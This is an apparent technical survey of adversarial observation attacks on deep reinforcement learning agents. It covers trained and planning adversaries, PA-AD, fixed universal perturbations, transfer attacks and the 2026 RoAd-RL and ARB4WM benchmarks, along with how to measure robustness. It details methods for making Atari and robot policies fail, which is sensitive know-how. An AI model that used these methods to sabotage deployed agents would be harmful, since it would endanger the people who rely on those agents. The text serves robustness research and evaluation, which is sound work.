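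Suppose an adversary can induce either of two wrong actions. The first lowers the return by 1 and leads to a safe state. The second lowers it by 0.1, because the clean policy would soon get back to its usual path. But the second action also takes the agent past a pit, where another induced action would lower the return by a further 10. An adversary that minimises the clean Q-value at each step chooses the first action and causes a loss of 1. One that plans ahead chooses the second and causes a loss of 10.1.

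Russo and Proutiere illustrate the difference with a 6 × 6 grid in which a policy loses one point per step until it reaches either of two opposite corners. The adversary can misreport the position by one cell. They computed the optimal adversary exactly, and from many starting cells it kept the policy from ever reaching either corner. Two gradient-based attacks did less damage overall. Sun and colleagues also prove that each of four types of step-by-step attack fails to find the strongest adversary in some tasks.

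### Training the adversary

The adversary's task is itself a Markov decision process in which the policy under attack is part of the environment. An adversary can therefore learn to plan ahead by ordinary reinforcement learning, without access to the policy's weights.

The main difficulty is the number of possible perturbations, because a DQN adversary would need a separate output for each one. Russo and Proutiere instead used DDPG, whose network can output a perturbation's values directly. A final layer shrinks any perturbation that exceeds the budget.

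They also found a simpler critic for attacks on deterministic policies. If the attacker can see the policy's actions, the adversary's critic can take the induced action as its input instead of the whole perturbed observation, because the value of a perturbation depends only on the true state and the action it induces.

One of their tests used MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and loses a point at every step, up to 200. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 on normalised observations, the average scores over 500 episodes were:

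| Attack | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −103.4 |
| Gradient-based | −134.6 |
| Trained adversary | −163.2 |
| Trained adversary with guided exploration | −173.6 |

The guided version uses the policy's weights during training. It sometimes supplements its random exploration with a step towards the policy's least probable action. The size of this step depends on the difference between the highest and lowest action probabilities, which Lin and colleagues use to choose when to attack. The difference only guides exploration here, and the adversary still learns from the reward which perturbations work.

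For Pong, Russo and Proutiere described each frame by four numbers: the ball's two coordinates and the height of each paddle. The adversary could change one of them by one pixel, for example by drawing a paddle slightly higher. This left so few options that a DQN could learn the attack. After 500 training episodes, the DQN brought a policy that normally achieved the maximum score down to nearly the minimum. The changes use whole grey levels, so they would survive storage as 8-bit values, unlike a uniform shift of 0.001. However, someone has to identify the right four numbers for the game.

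Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to simulated robots and trained the adversary with PPO. The adversary's network outputs a change to each entry of the observation, and the attack clips each change to between −ε and ε. The table gives the average reward of ordinary PPO policies over 50 episodes, with the ℓ∞ budget in brackets.

| Attack | Hopper (0.075) | Walker2d (0.05) | Ant (0.15) | HalfCheetah (0.15) |
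|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 5,687 | 7,117 |
| Critic from training | 1,464 | 3,424 | 4,934 | 5,761 |
| Largest change in action | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,759 | 1,836 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 268 | 489 |
| Trained adversary | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |

The negative rewards on Ant and HalfCheetah illustrate what planning adds. Robust Sarsa made these robots stop moving, which left them with a small positive reward, while the trained adversary made them run backwards. Running backwards takes a coordinated series of movements, which an adversary that treats each step separately is not designed to produce.

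For robust Sarsa and the trained adversary, Zhang and colleagues report the lowest returns they found after trying many training settings. More settings tend to give a lower minimum, so a comparison between attacks is fair only if each receives a similar amount of tuning. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing their adversary, because a neural network may not find the best attack. The policy's return under this adversary is therefore an upper limit on its worst-case return.

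### Separating the choice of action from the search for a perturbation

Training such an adversary is much harder for Atari. Its network would have to output a change for each of the 28,224 numbers in an observation, although the policy has at most 18 actions. Sun and colleagues avoid this with a method called PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), which divides the work between two parts:

1. The director, a network trained by reinforcement learning, receives the true state and chooses how the policy's behaviour should change.
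2. The actor, which is a gradient calculation and needs no training, searches within the budget for a perturbation that produces this change.

If the policy is deterministic, the director chooses an action and the actor tries to raise that action's score above all the others. The director therefore learns which of at most 18 actions to target, and the actor solves the same problem as a targeted attack on an image classifier. Because the director's reward depends on what actually happens, the director can also learn to avoid actions that the actor cannot induce. Always targeting the action with the lowest Q-value can lead to choosing such actions.

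For a policy that samples its actions, the director chooses a direction in which to shift the probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as it can in that direction. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one optimal adversary always makes the largest possible shift. Suppose there are two actions, and the permitted observations can give the better one any probability from 0.5 to 0.95. If lowering this probability reduces the return, lowering it to 0.5 reduces the return the most, so the adversary can ignore the values in between. For continuous actions, the director chooses a target action and the actor brings the policy's action as close to it as possible.

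Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible director produces an optimal adversary if the actor solves its part exactly. Their experiments did not guarantee either condition, since the actor used a single FGSM step and the director was a neural network that might not have learned the best strategy.

The table compares PA-AD with an adversary that outputs the whole perturbation itself, as in the 2021 work by Zhang and colleagues. Both adversaries trained for the same number of steps. The scores are averages for DQN policies over 1,000 episodes.

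| Game | ε | No attack | Lower top action | Lowest Q | Whole-perturbation adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 938 | 1,693 | 256 |
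| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 88 | 202 | 0 |

The adversary that output whole perturbations did about as much damage as random noise. It might have improved with more training, but the comparison shows how much it helps to solve the smaller problem instead. In Pong, PA-AD reduced the score from the maximum to the minimum with changes of a twentieth of a grey level.

PA-AD's advantage is not always clear. With momentum added to its gradient steps, the attack on the top action left the Seaquest policy with a score of 2,337, almost the same as PA-AD's 2,304. Against a Pong policy trained with A2C, a variant of A3C, the two attacks produced scores of −11 and −13, a difference well within the variation between episodes.

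On the simulated robots, with the same budgets as in the 2021 experiments, PA-AD left rewards of 160 on Hopper, 804 on Walker2d and −2,580 on Ant, all lower than those left by the adversary that Zhang and colleagues trained. On HalfCheetah, their adversary did more damage, leaving −660 compared with PA-AD's −356. The gap was largest on Ant, which has 111 numbers in its observation, while the other three robots have 11 or 17. PA-AD requires the policy's weights, so the whole-perturbation adversary remains useful when the attacker can only run the policy and the observation is short.

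All these trained adversaries can perturb every step without penalty, so they learn which action to induce but are not trained to perturb fewer steps. Subtracting a small penalty from the adversary's reward for each perturbed step would make it learn when to perturb as well. It would then perturb a step only when the expected loss of return, including later losses the perturbation could lead to, exceeded the penalty.

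## Measuring the fall in return

To measure how much return a policy can lose, an experimenter runs it under several conditions, using the same budget and, where possible, the same starting positions:

1. Run the policy without any perturbation to find its clean return.
2. Add random noise with the same norm and size as the adversary's perturbations.
3. Run several attacks of increasing strength, from a single gradient step to a trained adversary.
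4. Take the lowest average return under any attack as the estimate of the worst-case return.

The measured loss is the clean return minus this lowest return. The run with noise indicates how much of the loss comes from the size of the perturbation rather than its direction.

### Why the estimate is an upper bound

Each attack tested is an adversary that the budget permits, so the policy's expected return under it can't be below the worst-case return, but a stronger attack may bring it closer. For example, Sun and colleagues tested an Ant policy that was trained to resist attacks and had a reward of 5,359 without one. Its reward fell to 3,765 under one trained adversary and to 220 under PA-AD.

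A lower bound on the return requires a proof. Software can sometimes certify that no permitted perturbation changes a DQN's action at a given step. If it certifies every step of an episode, the adversary can't lower the return from that starting position. If it can't certify some steps, the experimenter has to try every combination of actions that the adversary might induce. With 20 such steps and three possible actions at each, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Zhang and colleagues consider this search impractical for typical tasks.

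The upper bound applies to expected returns, while an experiment produces averages over a limited number of episodes. The lowest average among many attacks tends to be too low, because it may come from an attack whose episodes had low returns by chance. If ten attacks were equally strong and each average had a standard error of 50, the lowest average would typically be about 77 below the true value. Running the apparently strongest attack again on new episodes removes this bias.

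### Impact

Scores in different games have different scales. Korkmaz makes them comparable by dividing the loss by the distance between the clean score and the worst score:

impact = (clean score − score under perturbation) / (clean score − worst score)

The worst score is what the policy gets by taking the worst action in every state. If a Pong policy's score falls from 21 to 0 and the worst score is −21, the impact is (21 − 0)/(21 + 21) = 0.5.

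Normalised impact does not measure how well a policy plays. A weaker Pong policy that falls from 7 to −7 also has an impact of 14/28 = 0.5, but it plays worse than the first policy both with and without the attack. Impact also does not show whether the attack turns a win into a loss. A policy still wins if its score falls from 21 to 1, an impact of 0.48, but loses if its score falls from 21 to −1, an impact of 0.52.

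When the clean score is only slightly above the worst score, the denominator is small, and a chance difference of a few points produces a large impact. The worst score also depends on how the experimenter identifies the worst action. Taking the action with the lowest estimated Q-value at each step can miss a more harmful sequence of actions, in which case an attack could have an impact above 1. Readers therefore need the raw scores as well.

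### Comparing the attack with noise

Kos and Song compared FGSM with random noise on an A3C policy for Pong. Noise with a maximum of 0.02 had little effect on the score, but a maximum of 0.05 or more reduced it severely. FGSM succeeded with much smaller changes, of 0.001 and 0.005 per pixel.

However, Kos and Song drew the noise for each pixel uniformly between 0 and β, so it could only make pixels brighter. It raised the brightness by β/2 on average, which at β = 0.05 is 0.025, or about six grey levels if brightness runs from 0 to 1. This average brightening accounts for three-quarters of the noise's squared ℓ2 size, and random variation between pixels accounts for the rest. The fall in return at β = 0.05 may therefore come mostly from the brighter image.

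The comparison still supports the claim that direction matters, because the harmless noise was larger than the harmful FGSM perturbations. For frames of 42 × 42 pixels, noise with β = 0.02 has a typical ℓ2 size of 0.48, while FGSM with ε = 0.001 has an ℓ2 size of 0.042, less than a tenth as large. The control suggested earlier, which randomly adds or subtracts ε at each pixel, would match the size of the FGSM perturbation and also leave the average brightness almost unchanged.

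Korkmaz compared the attacks with Gaussian noise of the same ℓ2 norm, choosing a norm at which the noise had little effect. The noise had an impact of between 0.03 and 0.08 in six Atari games. An elastic-net attack of that norm, computed separately for each observation, had an impact of 0.995 in Pong, so nearly all of the damage came from its direction. In JamesBond, the Carlini–Wagner attack had an impact of 0.038, the same as the noise.

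Experimenters also need to state how they drew the noise. The 2020 and 2021 papers by Zhang and colleagues both report an ordinary Hopper policy with an average clean return of about 3,167 and a standard deviation of 542, so it is probably the same policy. Under random noise with the same ℓ∞ budget, its average return was 2,915 in the first paper and 2,101 in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference over 50 episodes, so the two experiments probably drew the noise differently.

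### How a weak attack misleads

An ordinary Walker2d policy from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiments would look robust if tested only with the weaker attacks. The table lists its average rewards over 50 episodes under the attacks described earlier, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

| Perturbation | Reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,620 | – |
| Critic attack (lowest V) | 4,589 | 1% |
| Random noise | 4,480 | 3% |
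| Largest change in action | 4,469 | 3% |
| Sarsa attack without the smoothing penalty | 2,225 | 52% |
| Robust Sarsa | 914 | 80% |

The critic attack reduced the return less than random noise did, which suggests that its search was failing. Only the Sarsa attacks showed how much reward the policy could lose.

The noise run also changes the interpretation of the later Walker2d result. In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 experiments, the action-difference attack reduced another ordinary policy's reward by 36%, but random noise alone reduced it to 3,007, a loss of 33%. Noise of the same maximum size could therefore have caused most of the damage that seemed to come from the attack's direction.

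### Masked gradients and longer searches

A gradient attack can fail even when a harmful perturbation exists, because the gradient may be zero or point in an unhelpful direction. This problem is called gradient masking.

Suppose software rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before the network receives it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM doesn't change the image. But a change within the budget can still push pixels near a rounding threshold to the next level, which may change the action. The experimenter can often avoid this problem by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding.

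Several results suggest that an attack has missed something:

- Random noise lowers the return more than the gradient attack does.
- One step of FGSM lowers it more than many steps of PGD.
- The return rises when the budget grows, although the larger budget permits every perturbation that the smaller one does.
- Perturbations computed on another policy do more damage than those computed on the policy itself.

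Besides masking, another possible cause is that a longer step can pass through a region where the policy takes a different action and land in one where it takes the original action. Kos and Song mapped the actions their Pong policy would take around one frame, using the FGSM direction and a random direction at right angles to it, and found that the regions for different actions were small and fragmented. Whatever the cause, the experimenter already has a more harmful perturbation than the one the attack found, and the lower return is the better estimate.

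Running PGD for more steps checks whether the search stopped too early. Zhang and colleagues increased the number of steps from 10 to 50 for their most resistant Atari policies and found no further fall in reward. This check can't rule out masking, because 50 steps with a zero gradient get no further than 10. The number of steps also affects comparisons between policies. Zhang and colleagues attacked their own DQNs with at least 10 steps, but the results they quote from Fischer and colleagues came from a weaker attack with only four steps.

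### Episodes and training runs

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation across episodes divided by the square root of the number of episodes. Under the action-difference attack, the Walker2d policy's reward had a standard deviation of 716. The standard error is therefore 226 with 10 episodes, 101 with 50 and 23 with 1,000. The difference of 11 in the table above between random noise and the action-difference attack is far too small to rank them.

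Korkmaz averaged over only 10 episodes. In TimePilot, the Carlini–Wagner attack had an impact of 0.334 with a standard error of 0.107, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.58. This suggests that the attack has some effect, but the interval is too wide to show how large the effect is.

An average can also hide large differences between episodes. A robot with an average return of 2,000 may fall immediately in half of its episodes and earn 4,000 in the rest. The spread of returns, or the average of the worst few episodes, shows this.

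Running more episodes measures one policy more precisely but doesn't show how other policies from the same training method would perform. Training runs that differ only in random seed can produce policies that differ greatly in robustness. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained at least 15 policies per task with each of the two methods they compared for PPO. For DDPG, they trained 11 policies with each method and reported the one with the median reward under the strongest attack.

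The median limits the influence of one unusual run. If five policies earn rewards of 200, 250, 300, 350 and 3,000 under attack, their median is 300. Their mean is 820, far above four of the five, and reporting only the best policy would give 3,000.

### RoAd-RL

Two benchmarks from June 2026 apply the same tests to many policies. In RoAd-RL, Mohan and colleagues tested six policies on the lunar lander and driving tasks described earlier. They trained the policies with DQN, PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC), a method for continuous actions. They combined each policy with one of three attacks or none, and with one of seven defences or none, which gives 192 combinations. They ran each combination for 600 episodes spread over five budgets from 0 to 0.05.

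The benchmark's main score is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the area the clean return would give. A score of 1 means no loss on average. This average can hide a collapse at the largest budget. For example, a policy would score 0.75 if it kept its full return up to a budget of 0.025 and its return then fell linearly to zero at 0.05. A policy whose return fell linearly from its clean value to half that value at 0.05 would also score 0.75.

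The table gives the scores for the lunar lander without a defence. JSMA is an attack that changes only the two most influential numbers at each iteration.

| Policy | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| SAC | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| PPO | 1.28 | 1.43 | 1.47 |

FGSM lowered the return most for the DQN policy and PGD did so for the SAC policy, so testing with only one of them would have underestimated the fall in return for one policy. PGD took ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, which can leave some observation values changed by less than the full budget, while FGSM changes every value by the full budget. This may explain why FGSM did better against the DQN. Both attacks also raise a training-style loss rather than directly lowering the return, so an attack that reaches a higher loss can still lower the return less.

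The PPO policy was weak to begin with, and small perturbations sometimes improved its play, so Mohan and colleagues don't interpret its scores above 1 as robustness. In the driving task, the PPO policy scored exactly 1.000 with every attack and defence, including defences that badly disrupted another policy. The PPO policy may have chosen the same actions whatever it observed, which would make it immune to perturbations even if it drove badly.

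Some defences did more harm than the attacks. Replacing suspicious observations with earlier ones reduced the lander DQN's score under FGSM from 0.79 to −2.02. Averaging the last three observations raised the lander SAC policy's score under PGD from 0.59 to 0.75, but in the driving task it reduced the SAC policy's score from about 1.00 to 0.54. Experimenters therefore have to measure a defence's effect on the clean return too.

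The benchmark compares the attacks with clean runs but not with random noise, so it can't separate the effect of a perturbation's direction from that of its size. The attacks also use the policy's gradient without accounting for the defence, which may make some defences look more effective than they are.

### Agents with a learned world model

The other benchmark covers Dreamer agents, which learn a model of how their environment behaves and learn their policy from sequences of states that the model predicts. A Dreamer agent turns each camera image into a compact internal state that also carries a memory of earlier images, so a perturbed image can affect later actions even if the later images are clean.

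In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of Dreamer on ten robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld and ten control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. They used random noise and five attack objectives, running each objective with one and with ten gradient steps, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The table gives the scores of R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four on average. The first row is the clean score, and the others are averaged over a range of ℓ∞ budgets, as in RoAd-RL.

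| Perturbation | MetaWorld | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Random noise | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Change the action distribution | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Make the choice of action more random | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Lower the estimated value | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Shift the internal state | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Widen the gap between predicted and inferred state | 0.65 | 0.42 |

All five attacks reduced return much more than noise did. Across the 80 combinations of agent and task, lowering the estimated value was the strongest attack in 32 and making actions more random in 28. Changing the action distribution was the strongest in only 12, so a test limited to that attack would usually have missed the lowest score.

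The critic attack that barely affected the Walker2d policy was also designed to lower the estimated value. One possible reason for the difference is that a Dreamer agent's policy and value estimate use the same internal state, so a perturbation that changes this state enough to lower the value may also disrupt the action. In any case, an attack's failure on one kind of agent is a poor reason to leave it out of tests on another.

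Zhang, Tan and colleagues call their scores "clean-normalized", but they divide by a fixed maximum rather than by each agent's clean return. On the Control Suite, Dreamer-Pro had a clean score of 0.86 and the original Dreamer had 0.94, so part of the gap between their scores under attack comes from the gap between their clean scores. Each agent's overall average also includes its score under random noise, which makes the agents look more robust than an average over the attacks alone would.

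The score also depended on which frames the attack perturbed. On four Control Suite tasks, R2-Dreamer scored 0.44 when the value attack perturbed every frame, 0.68 when it perturbed only the first half of the episode and 0.74 when it perturbed only the second half. Perturbing every second frame gave 0.68, and every sixth frame gave 0.94.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute the greater harm from early perturbations to errors that persist in the agent's memory. Drift could produce the same pattern in an agent without memory, because a robot that falls in the first half may earn little in the second. Resetting the agent's memory at the halfway point without moving the robot would help separate the two explanations.

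The benchmark also included defences that process each image before the agent receives it. JPEG compression and median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, recovered part of the lost return when the attack did not account for them. They recovered less when the attack accounted for them, using an approximate gradient where necessary. Of the eight tasks tested, the defences recovered the least on Cartpole Balance, where the agent has to see a thin pole clearly.

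## Applying one direction to every observation

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each observation. An adversary could instead compute a single perturbation and add it to every observation in an episode, which would take much less computation. If the smallest-margin direction at one observation lowers the return when the adversary adds it to every observation, the policy must respond to the same pattern in many different situations.

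Applying one direction to every observation is not guaranteed to work, because in a deep network the gradient of the score margin changes from one observation to the next. A vector that closes the margin between the chosen action and another action in one frame may have no effect in a different frame, or may even widen the margin.

### High-sensitivity directions

In 2022, Korkmaz defined a vector v as a high-sensitivity direction for a policy if some size ε meets two conditions:

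- The return falls sharply when the policy receives s + εv instead of s at every step.
- The return stays about the same when a random vector of equal ℓ2 length replaces εv.

The second condition keeps ε small, because a large enough random vector would also disrupt the policy. The definition sets no threshold for a sharp fall, so the property is a matter of degree.

Korkmaz first considers a simpler definition, in which v only has to change the policy's action where a random vector doesn't. She rejects it because an observation in a game has no correct label. The new action may be as good as the old one or better, so any harm from the change has to be measured by the return.

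A definition of a high-sensitivity direction that uses the return depends on the game as well as the network. Vectors in two different games might change the same number of actions, but only the vector in the game where those changes reduce the return more would count as a high-sensitivity direction.

### Why a linear policy has such directions

Korkmaz proves that these directions exist for a policy with linear scores, where action k has the score w_k·s. Adding εw_b to the observation s raises the score of action b by ε‖w_b‖², the most that any vector of the same ℓ2 length can raise it. Because the weights don't depend on the observation, this is true at every step of the episode.

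The proof assumes the following:

- The weight vectors overlap only partly. The product w_k·w_b is less than α times the squared length of the shorter vector, for some α below 1.
- No weight vector is more than β times as long as another.
- In the states that provide much of the reward, the best action leads every other action by at least c and at most d.
- In a large share of those states, action b earns nothing.

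Adding εw_b raises any other action's score by less than εα‖w_b‖², so b gains at least ε(1 − α)‖w_b‖² on each of them. Before the change, b's score is at most d below the highest, so b has the highest score at every observation once ε exceeds d/((1 − α)‖w_b‖²). Korkmaz uses twice this value. A random vector of equal length barely changes the scores when the observation has many numbers (see the second section).

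Suppose an Atari policy has perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, and its margins lie between 0.1 and 1. A step slightly longer than 1 along w_b makes b the top action at every observation. A random step of length 1 typically changes the difference between two scores by √2/168, or about 0.008, far too little to overturn a margin of 0.1.

The smallest-margin direction at an observation where the policy chooses a is w_b − w_a. In this example, a step of length 1 along it raises b by 1.41 relative to a and by 0.71 relative to every other action. The same direction therefore also pushes the policy towards b at observations where it chooses a third action, but half as fast.

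The proposition shows that a nearly linear policy would have shared directions without any special cause. It assumes that the gradients are the same everywhere, so it can't establish that deep policies are nearly linear. It also leaves out drift, since each state's reward depends only on the action taken there.

### One direction from one random observation

Korkmaz tested this on policies trained with double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces the overestimation of Q-values, in six Atari games. She computed directions with the elastic-net and Carlini–Wagner methods and applied them in three ways: a new direction for each observation, one direction from a random observation in a different episode of the same game, and one direction from a different game.

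Every perturbation had the same ℓ2 size as Gaussian noise that did little harm. The table gives the average impact over ten episodes in the same-game tests. An impact of 1 means the score fell to the level of always taking the worst action.

| Game | Noise | Elastic-net, new each time | Elastic-net, one direction | Carlini–Wagner, new each time | Carlini–Wagner, one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
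| BankHeist | 0.078 | 0.646 | 0.764 | 0.694 | 0.118 |
| RoadRunner | 0.027 | 0.821 | 0.961 | 0.876 | 0.649 |
| JamesBond | 0.038 | 0.098 | 0.612 | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.054 | 0.750 | 0.980 | 0.646 | 0.956 |
| TimePilot | 0.031 | 0.815 | 0.517 | 0.334 | 0.228 |
| Pong | 0.045 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With elastic-net directions, applying one direction to every observation did more damage than using a new direction for each in five of the six games, although the difference in Pong was negligible. The single direction did far more damage than noise in all six games.

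The Carlini–Wagner results are much weaker. A single direction had more impact than a new direction for each observation only in CrazyClimber, and the two tied in Pong. In BankHeist, the impact fell from 0.694 to 0.118, too close to the effect of noise to distinguish over ten episodes. The single direction clearly did more harm than noise only in RoadRunner, CrazyClimber and Pong.

This difference matters for the claim that smallest-margin directions are shared. The Carlini–Wagner method minimises the ℓ2 norm, which Korkmaz also used to set the perturbation size, so its directions should be closer to the true smallest-margin direction than the sparser directions of the elastic-net method. Yet the elastic-net directions worked better when applied to other observations.

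Korkmaz doesn't report how many source observations or trained policies each figure covers. If each figure came from a single direction, the standard errors reflect only the variation between episodes, and a direction from another random observation might give a quite different result. She also doesn't give the ℓ2 sizes of the perturbations, so readers can't convert them to grey levels or compare them with the budgets in other papers.

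### Repeating the same mistake

A direction computed for one observation and applied to all of them can do more harm than directions computed separately for each. In JamesBond, Korkmaz found that the separate directions made the policy choose a different wrong action in each state, while the single direction kept pushing it towards action 12. The player has to jump over obstacles, and repeating action 12 kept it from jumping far enough. In CrazyClimber, the single direction kept the player stuck in a position from which almost any other action would have freed it.

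Wrong actions can cancel out if they vary. Suppose a perturbation makes a Pong paddle take 20 wrong steps. If each goes up or down at random, the paddle typically ends four or five steps from where it should be, but if they all go up, it ends 20 steps away.

An adversary that chooses a new perturbation at each step could choose the same one every time, so the best such adversary reduces the return at least as much as any fixed perturbation of the same size. When a fixed direction reduces the return more than an attack computed separately for each observation, as in JamesBond, the separate attack was not the best possible. It perturbed each observation in the direction where the smallest change would switch the action, regardless of how the new action would affect the return.

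Korkmaz also recorded which action the policy chose with the perturbation and which it would have chosen without it. The table gives the share of changed actions that went to the action the policy switched to most often, or to two similar actions in RoadRunner.

| Game | Favoured action | Share of changed actions |
|---|---|---|
| CrazyClimber | 1 | 71% |
| BankHeist | 16 | 38% |
| JamesBond | 12 | 35% |
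| RoadRunner | 4 and 12 (both move left) | 28% |
| TimePilot | 1 | 19% |

RoadRunner has 18 actions, so if the changed actions were evenly spread, at most about 12% would go to those two, well below the observed 28%. Korkmaz writes that the JamesBond direction shifted all actions towards action 12, but about two-thirds of the changed actions were not action 12. A policy may also often rank the same few actions second, so that any disturbance would bring them out. The shares therefore need to be compared with those under noise strong enough to change a similar number of actions.

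In Pong, BankHeist and CrazyClimber, the perturbation greatly changed the actions the policy would have chosen from clean observations, which suggests that the episode had drifted into different states. In the other three games, those choices stayed much the same, so more of the effect came directly from changed actions in familiar states.

### Perturbations prepared from many observations

Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, built fixed perturbations from a whole recorded episode instead of one observation. They adapted a method from image classification known as the universal adversarial perturbation:

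1. Record one episode and keep the observations where the policy prefers some actions to others more strongly than average.
2. Start with a perturbation of zero and add it to each of these observations in turn.
3. Wherever the policy still chooses its original action, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that switches it. Add this to the perturbation and limit every entry to ε.
4. Repeat until the perturbation changes the action at 95% of the recorded observations or the search reaches its limit on repetitions.

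One version changes each of the four stacked frames differently, and another makes the same change to all four. A third, simpler method averages the loss gradients over recorded observations and takes the sign of the result. Tekgul and colleagues tested these attacks on DQN, PPO and A2C policies for Pong, Breakout and Freeway. The table gives the DQN policies' average scores over ten episodes with an ℓ∞ limit on the perturbation of 0.01, about two and a half grey levels.

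| Perturbation | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 34 |
| FGSM, new for each observation | −21 | 0 |
| Fixed, different for each frame | −21 | 2.1 |
| Fixed, same for all four frames | −19.8 | 4.0 |
| Fixed, from averaged gradients | −21 | 0.5 |

Random noise within the same limits had no significant effect. The version with a different change for each frame cut the return by more than half for every game and algorithm once ε reached 0.004, about one grey level. It was usually the most harmful attack after FGSM.

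These results independently support the claim that a fixed perturbation can ruin an ordinary policy's play. They don't reproduce Korkmaz's whole result, because Tekgul and colleagues computed each fixed perturbation from many observations, using the same policy and game that they attacked. They also found that computing a new perturbation for each observation usually did more harm than using a fixed one, which differs from Korkmaz's ranking with elastic-net directions. One likely reason is that FGSM uses the full allowed perturbation size to lower the top action's probability, while the elastic-net method searches for the nearest boundary, and Korkmaz then rescaled the result.

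A fixed perturbation has practical advantages for an attacker. In the Pong test, the version with different changes for each frame took about 36 seconds to prepare and 0.027 milliseconds to add to an observation, compared with 1.3 milliseconds for FGSM. Both are fast enough for a game with about 16 milliseconds between frames. However, FGSM needs all four frames to compute its perturbation, so the attacker has to alter frames that the policy has already stored. If a fixed perturbation is the same for all four frames, the attacker can add it to each one as it arrives.

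On simulated robots, the fixed perturbations needed a much larger budget. Tekgul and colleagues attacked PPO policies for Walker2d and Humanoid by lowering the estimated value V. Effective attacks required an ε of about 0.2, four times the Walker2d budget in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Attacking V is a poor way to find perturbations that cause harmful actions, so the large budget may be due more to the choice of objective than to the difficulty of finding a fixed direction.

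Another method, CopyCAT, developed by Hussenot and colleagues, comes closer to the linear proposition. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), it computes one perturbation for each target action. Each perturbation raises that action's average probability over a set of recorded observations, much as adding w_b favours action b in a linear policy. The survey rates fixed perturbations as less effective than those tailored to each observation, but preparing a fixed one takes only tens to thousands of passes through the network, and using it takes none.

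### How far the gradients agree

A fixed direction is more likely to work if the loss gradients at different observations point in similar directions. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measures this agreement without running an attack. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the i-th of n observations, and let

L = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ.

The main direction G is the unit vector along which the gradients have the largest average squared component. It is the eigenvector of L with the largest eigenvalue, and finding it is the same calculation as principal component analysis without subtracting the mean.

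To compare two sets of observations, Korkmaz takes the main direction of one set, computes the average squared component of the other set's gradients along it, and divides by the largest average those gradients have along any direction. The result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose each observation had two numbers and an episode had three gradients, (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1). The average squared component is 8/3 along the first axis, which is the main direction, and 1/3 along the second. If another episode's main direction were the second axis, the result would be (1/3)/(8/3) = 1/8.

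Korkmaz compared clean episodes with other clean episodes and with episodes under attack, using double DQN policies and observations from ten episodes.

| Game | Another clean set | Carlini–Wagner attack | Elastic-net attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| BankHeist | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| RoadRunner | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Pong | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Even 0.49 is far above chance. If the main direction accounted for a tenth of the gradients' total squared length, a random direction would score about 0.0004. The policies are therefore sensitive in some of the same directions from one episode to the next.

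The quotient squares the components, which removes their signs, so a high quotient doesn't mean that adding the main direction to every observation would do harm. In the small example, a step along the first axis would raise the loss at the first observation and lower it at the second. The loss gradient is small where the policy is almost certain of its action, so observations where the policy is uncertain carry more weight in the quotient. Changing the action at those observations may have little effect on the return.

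Pong has the lowest agreement between clean sets, yet a single direction reduced the Pong policy to its worst score in the 2022 experiment. Agreement between gradients therefore predicts damage poorly in this case, perhaps because Pong policies are so easy to defeat that even an imperfectly aligned direction is enough. The low quotients under attack show that the main direction often changes once the adversary intervenes. A linear policy's gradients would change much less, so these results are evidence against treating deep policies as linear over a whole attacked episode.

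### Transfer to other policies and training algorithms

A perturbation computed for one policy can also work against another. Huang and colleagues tested this on the same four Atari games as their white-box attacks. They computed FGSM perturbations with one well-trained policy and applied them to another, trained with the same algorithm or a different one, for every available pair of policies.

The attacks became less effective as the adversary knew less about the target. Perturbations computed from the target's own weights reduced the return most, followed by those from a policy trained with the same algorithm, and then those from a policy trained with a different algorithm. In most games, even perturbations from a different algorithm greatly reduced the return, especially at larger values of ε.

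For most games and algorithms, ℓ1 attacks computed from a policy trained with a different algorithm worked nearly as well as those computed from the target policy. As in Korkmaz's experiment, the sparse perturbations transferred best. One possible reason is that a large change to a few pixels can resemble an object, such as the fake ball that Huang and colleagues found in Pong, and every competent policy for the game has to respond to a ball. The effect of a faint pattern across the whole screen may depend more on the details of one network's weights.

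These experiments used a new perturbation for each observation, so they show that two policies are sensitive to similar changes in the same frame, but don't test whether either policy is sensitive to the same change in every frame. All the policies also had the same network architecture.

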